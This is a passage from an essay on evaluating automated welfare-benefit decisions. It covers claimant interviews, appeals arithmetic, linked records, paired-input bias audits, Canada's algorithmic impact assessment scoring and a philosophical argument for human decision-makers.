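Interviews can reveal harms that don't appear in any office's records. After her claim is refused, the warehouse worker might borrow from her sister, stop buying painkillers, spend eleven hours on the phone and advise a neighbour not to bother applying. A survey designer might not think to ask about any of this until a claimant mentions it. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that asking people who seem to understand claimants isn't enough. They found no credible evidence that British non-claimants guessed more accurately if they had claimed other benefits or knew current claimants.

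Even a few interviews can reveal common problems. If researchers picked 22 claimants at random, as many as Bennett and colleagues interviewed about benefit reviews, the chance that at least one had suffered a harm affecting a tenth of all claimants would be

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

A small set of interviews may have only about a 20 per cent chance of revealing a harm that affects one claimant in a hundred. Once interviews have revealed a harm, the agency can ask about it in a survey of a much larger random sample. Claimants can also help choose which outcomes to measure before a trial begins. Officials might measure the number of appeals, while claimants might care more about how many hours an appeal takes.

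People who gave up on a claim are the hardest to reach. Researchers often recruit through charities, support groups or lists of appellants, so they meet people who found help. Someone who abandoned the online form partway through never received a decision and may not be on any of those lists. An agency can reach some of these people if it keeps a record of unfinished claims, asks for a phone number on the first page and gets permission to call later. Researchers should offer interviews by phone and in person, because an online study would exclude the same people as an online-only service. They should also report how many people they failed to contact.

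Even a frank and detailed interview can't show whether replacing officers harmed the worker, because she doesn't know what an officer would have decided.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals seem to offer a direct count of wrong decisions. Suppose the agency's software refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 claimants appeal, and the tribunal reverses 600 of the refusals. Suppose also that the tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If *u* is the number of wrong refusals among the 9,000 that nobody appealed, the share of all refusals that were wrong is

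(600 + *u*) / 10,000.

If all 9,000 claimants who didn't appeal were rightly refused, *u* is zero and the share is 6 per cent. If all of them were entitled to the benefit but were too ill, discouraged or badly informed to appeal, the share is 96 per cent. The tribunal's reversal rate of 60 per cent doesn't narrow this range, because claimants who appealed may differ from those who didn't. They may have appealed because they had strong cases, or because a relative could write a good letter.

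The agency could solve this problem by picking 400 of the 9,000 unappealed refusals at random and having specialists decide them again. If the specialists find 80 of them wrong, the estimated share is 20 per cent, plus or minus about 4 points. This implies about 1,800 wrong refusals among the 9,000 and 2,400 altogether, or about 24 per cent of all refusals, plus or minus roughly 3.5 points. The sample would therefore narrow the range of possible values from 90 percentage points to about 7.

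The specialists must be able to collect new evidence. If the software refused someone because a hospital letter was missing, a specialist who only reads the same file may confirm the refusal, whereas a phone call might produce the letter. The agency should also include some awards among the files, so that the specialists do not assume every file was a refusal.

Specialists make mistakes too, and the agency can correct for this if it knows how often. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of wrong refusals and mistakenly object to 5 per cent of correct ones. If they mark 20 per cent of the sample as wrong, the true share is

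(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.18,

and the estimate for all 10,000 refusals falls from 24 to 22 per cent.

Trends in appeals are as hard to interpret as totals. If the agency moves its appeals online and the number filed drops from 1,000 to 500, successful appeals might also halve, even if the decisions are no better. A charity's campaign could double the number of successful appeals without the decisions getting worse.

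Complaints have the same problem, and agencies often group them in ways that hide what went wrong. Dong and colleagues quote an Australian government report for 2019–20, which recorded 276,589 feedback contacts. A single category, covering 32.1 per cent of them, combined long waits, missing payments and rejected claims. If automation shortened waits but caused more claims to be rejected by mistake, the total for that category might not change. They also quote the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which reported that 87,000 of 146,000 checks on claims had changed an award. That figure doesn't show how many of the changes were right.

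### Linked administrative records

Researchers can find out what happened to claimants over several years by linking the agency's decisions to other official records, such as tax returns, hospital admissions, court judgments for debt and applications for emergency housing. The Colorado child-protection trial and the Indiana study both did this. With linked records, researchers do not have to find each person again or rely on anyone's memory, and they can include people who would not answer a survey.

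Linking requires personal data that people gave to different offices for different purposes. A common arrangement protects privacy by dividing up the work:

1. A separate body receives the names and dates of birth, matches the people and replaces their names with codes.
2. The researchers receive the decisions and outcomes with the codes but without the names.
3. They work in a secure facility, whose staff check every table before it leaves so that nobody can recognise an individual.

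The third step can conflict with the study's purpose. If the rules forbid publishing any count below ten, researchers may be unable to report that software wrongly refused six people with a rare illness.

The researchers also need legal permission to use each source, and getting it can take longer than the analysis. Some of the checks resemble those for the software itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which explains the questionnaire that federal departments complete for automated systems, tells departments to consult their privacy officials. Those officials should confirm that existing privacy assessments cover the system's use of personal information, and that any personal information the project collects or creates is demonstrably necessary for the programme. A department planning a long study should raise the study's needs at the same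 time, because researchers cannot link decision logs in the fifth year if the department has promised to delete them after two.

Failed matches can bias the results, because people who lose their homes are harder to trace. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claimants are evicted, and matching succeeds for 95 per cent of the claimants who kept their homes but only 70 per cent of those who were evicted. The linked data then contain 8,550 people who kept their homes and 700 who did not, an eviction rate of 7.6 per cent instead of 10. If the software causes more evictions than officers do, this error will make the difference in eviction rates look smaller.

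Office records track people's contact with services rather than their well-being. A tenant who moves out before the landlord goes to court will not appear in eviction records. Hospital data can be misleading too. If someone loses their health insurance because of a refusal, they may stop going to the doctor, and the records will show fewer visits, as if their health had improved. Researchers can look for outcomes that depend less on access to care, such as deaths, but deaths are rare, so this requires very large samples. They can also interview some of the people whose visits stopped.

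Linked records supply the outcomes, but the agency still needs a human holdout or another credible comparison group.

### Paired-input audits

Changing the claimant's sex on stored claims and rerunning the software, as in the earlier example, is a paired-input audit. With language models, some decisions may change by chance, so the evaluator should also rerun the original files unchanged. Suppose that changing the sex on 10,000 claims alters 130 decisions, and rerunning the original files alters 120. Most of the 130 changes then probably have nothing to do with sex. The direction of the changes is more informative, because chance alone would split the 130 about evenly, with roughly 54 to 76 going against women. If 95 go against women and 35 in their favour, the model is almost certainly treating the sexes differently.

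Changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination that depends on a combination of characteristics. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that Black women faced different outcomes from both Black men and white women. In the table's invented example, the same 1,000 files go through the system four times.

| Share of files approved | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 55% |
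| Black | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An auditor who reported only the averages for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, would find no disparity even if Black men and white women had a success rate 10 percentage points lower than Black women and white men. Testing every combination of five characteristics with two values each requires 32 versions of every file.

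The audit must also present files to the software the way the agency does. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a disparity that appeared when language models chose between candidates but was not apparent when they scored each résumé individually. If an agency asks its software which of two claimants should get the last rehabilitation place, an audit that has the software score them one at a time could miss such a disparity.

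### Canada's impact assessment

Some governments try to anticipate effects on people before they deploy a system. Canadian departments must complete an impact assessment when the design phase begins and again before production. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, with a maximum raw score of 169.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
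| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health and income, how long a decision lasts, and whether the department can reverse it. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level. Level I is up to 25 per cent, Level II is up to 50, Level III is up to 75, and Level IV is anything higher.

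Suppose the benefits software has a raw score of 95, which is 56 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If it has 62 points for reducing risks, the department may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score, which leaves about 81 points, or 48 per cent, and moves the system down to Level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. A single point can therefore change how much peer review and human involvement the department must provide. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages Employment Insurance work, the raw score was 30. That put the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice.

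The assessment is useful because it makes officials consider who might suffer before they spend the money. But it is a department's forecast about its own project. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated whether its decisions cause lasting harm could therefore score lower than one that has found that they do.

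The score also doesn't account for what officers would have decided without the software. Two agencies could give identical answers about similar software and get the same score, even if one is replacing careful officers and the other is replacing officers who get a third of claims wrong. The software might harm claimants at the first agency and help them at the second.

Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes at every level, in addition to completing the questionnaire. Researchers could use those results to test the questionnaire's forecasts by checking whether Level III systems cause more wrongful refusals or hardship than Level I systems. They would have to account for changes in the questionnaire, because an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 risk questions. They would also have to allow for the stricter safeguards at higher levels,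 which might prevent harm and so make a dangerous system look safe.

### Whether people deserve a human decision

Suppose the agency used all these methods and found that claimants did equally well under officers and software. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that replacing the officers could still wrong the claimants, even if the software always reached the conclusion human experts would have reached.

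Susienka's argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant. It starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. Susienka argues that when a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires another person to bear its moral weight. That person has to endorse the decision for this particular individual and understand what it will mean for them. In Susienka's view, AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and a judge who merely reports the software's sentence also fails to bear that weight.

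Susienka thinks something is missing even when the machine makes no mistake, so this concern differs from the familiar worry that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. The people who hand over the decision also lose something. A judge who has to sentence actual defendants keeps facing the question of whether the law is just, and Susienka fears that people who stop making such decisions will also stop feeling responsible for their society. Adding a human who can override the software may not help, because pressure to be efficient will discourage overrides. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

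Part of the argument depends on a contrast between judging individuals and judging by statistics. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case", but goes too far in claiming that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. A good doctor who recommends surgery for a patient relies on how similar patients have fared, and the patient would be worse off if the doctor ignored this. The more plausible complaint is that a system may leave out something important about the patient. This is sometimes true, and evaluators can check for it.

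The main reply is that human decisions can wrong people too. A claimant who waits eight months for an officer may lose her home before anyone recognises her as an individual. If two people with the same injury get different decisions because one officer is stricter, at least one of them has a reasonable complaint. An officer who distrusts people with foreign names shows them less respect than software that ignores names. Many human decisions also fail Susienka's test. For example, the Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim did not bear the moral weight of refusing it.

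Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option if the alternative is delay, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge, which Susienka would not necessarily prevent. But Susienka regards these as compromises and worries that each one will weaken the incentive to hire and train people. The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the argument supports only attentive human decisions. An agency that keeps officers for the sake of claimants' dignity has to give them enough time to read the files.

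Measurement can settle several points in this dispute. Evaluators can find out how long claimants wait under each arrangement, how often officers disagree with each other, whether officers treat some groups worse, and whether they read the evidence before refusing someone. They can also ask whether people prefer a human decision when an AI is exactly as fast and accurate as public servants. Dong and colleagues' British participants slightly preferred the human decision in that case. The AI's average score was 45.4, where 50 would have meant no preference.

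A field experiment could test this with real decisions. The agency would identify kinds of claim on which officers and software agree about 99 per cent of the time, assign those claims at random to one or the other, and tell each claimant truthfully whether an officer or the software had decided. The two groups would get almost the same decisions. If refused claimants in the software group felt less respected than those refused by an officer, or were less likely to apply for help again, the cause would be the use of software to decide their claims.

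The experiment would not settle whether using the software had wronged the claimants. Someone can suffer an injustice without noticing it, or feel insulted by a fair procedure. If a human decision takes three weeks longer, evaluators can measure the debts that claimants run up in those weeks, but they can't calculate how much debt is worth accepting for recognition by a person. Susienka's proposal for public deliberation is reasonable here, as long as claimants have a large part in it, since other people tend to misjudge their preferences.
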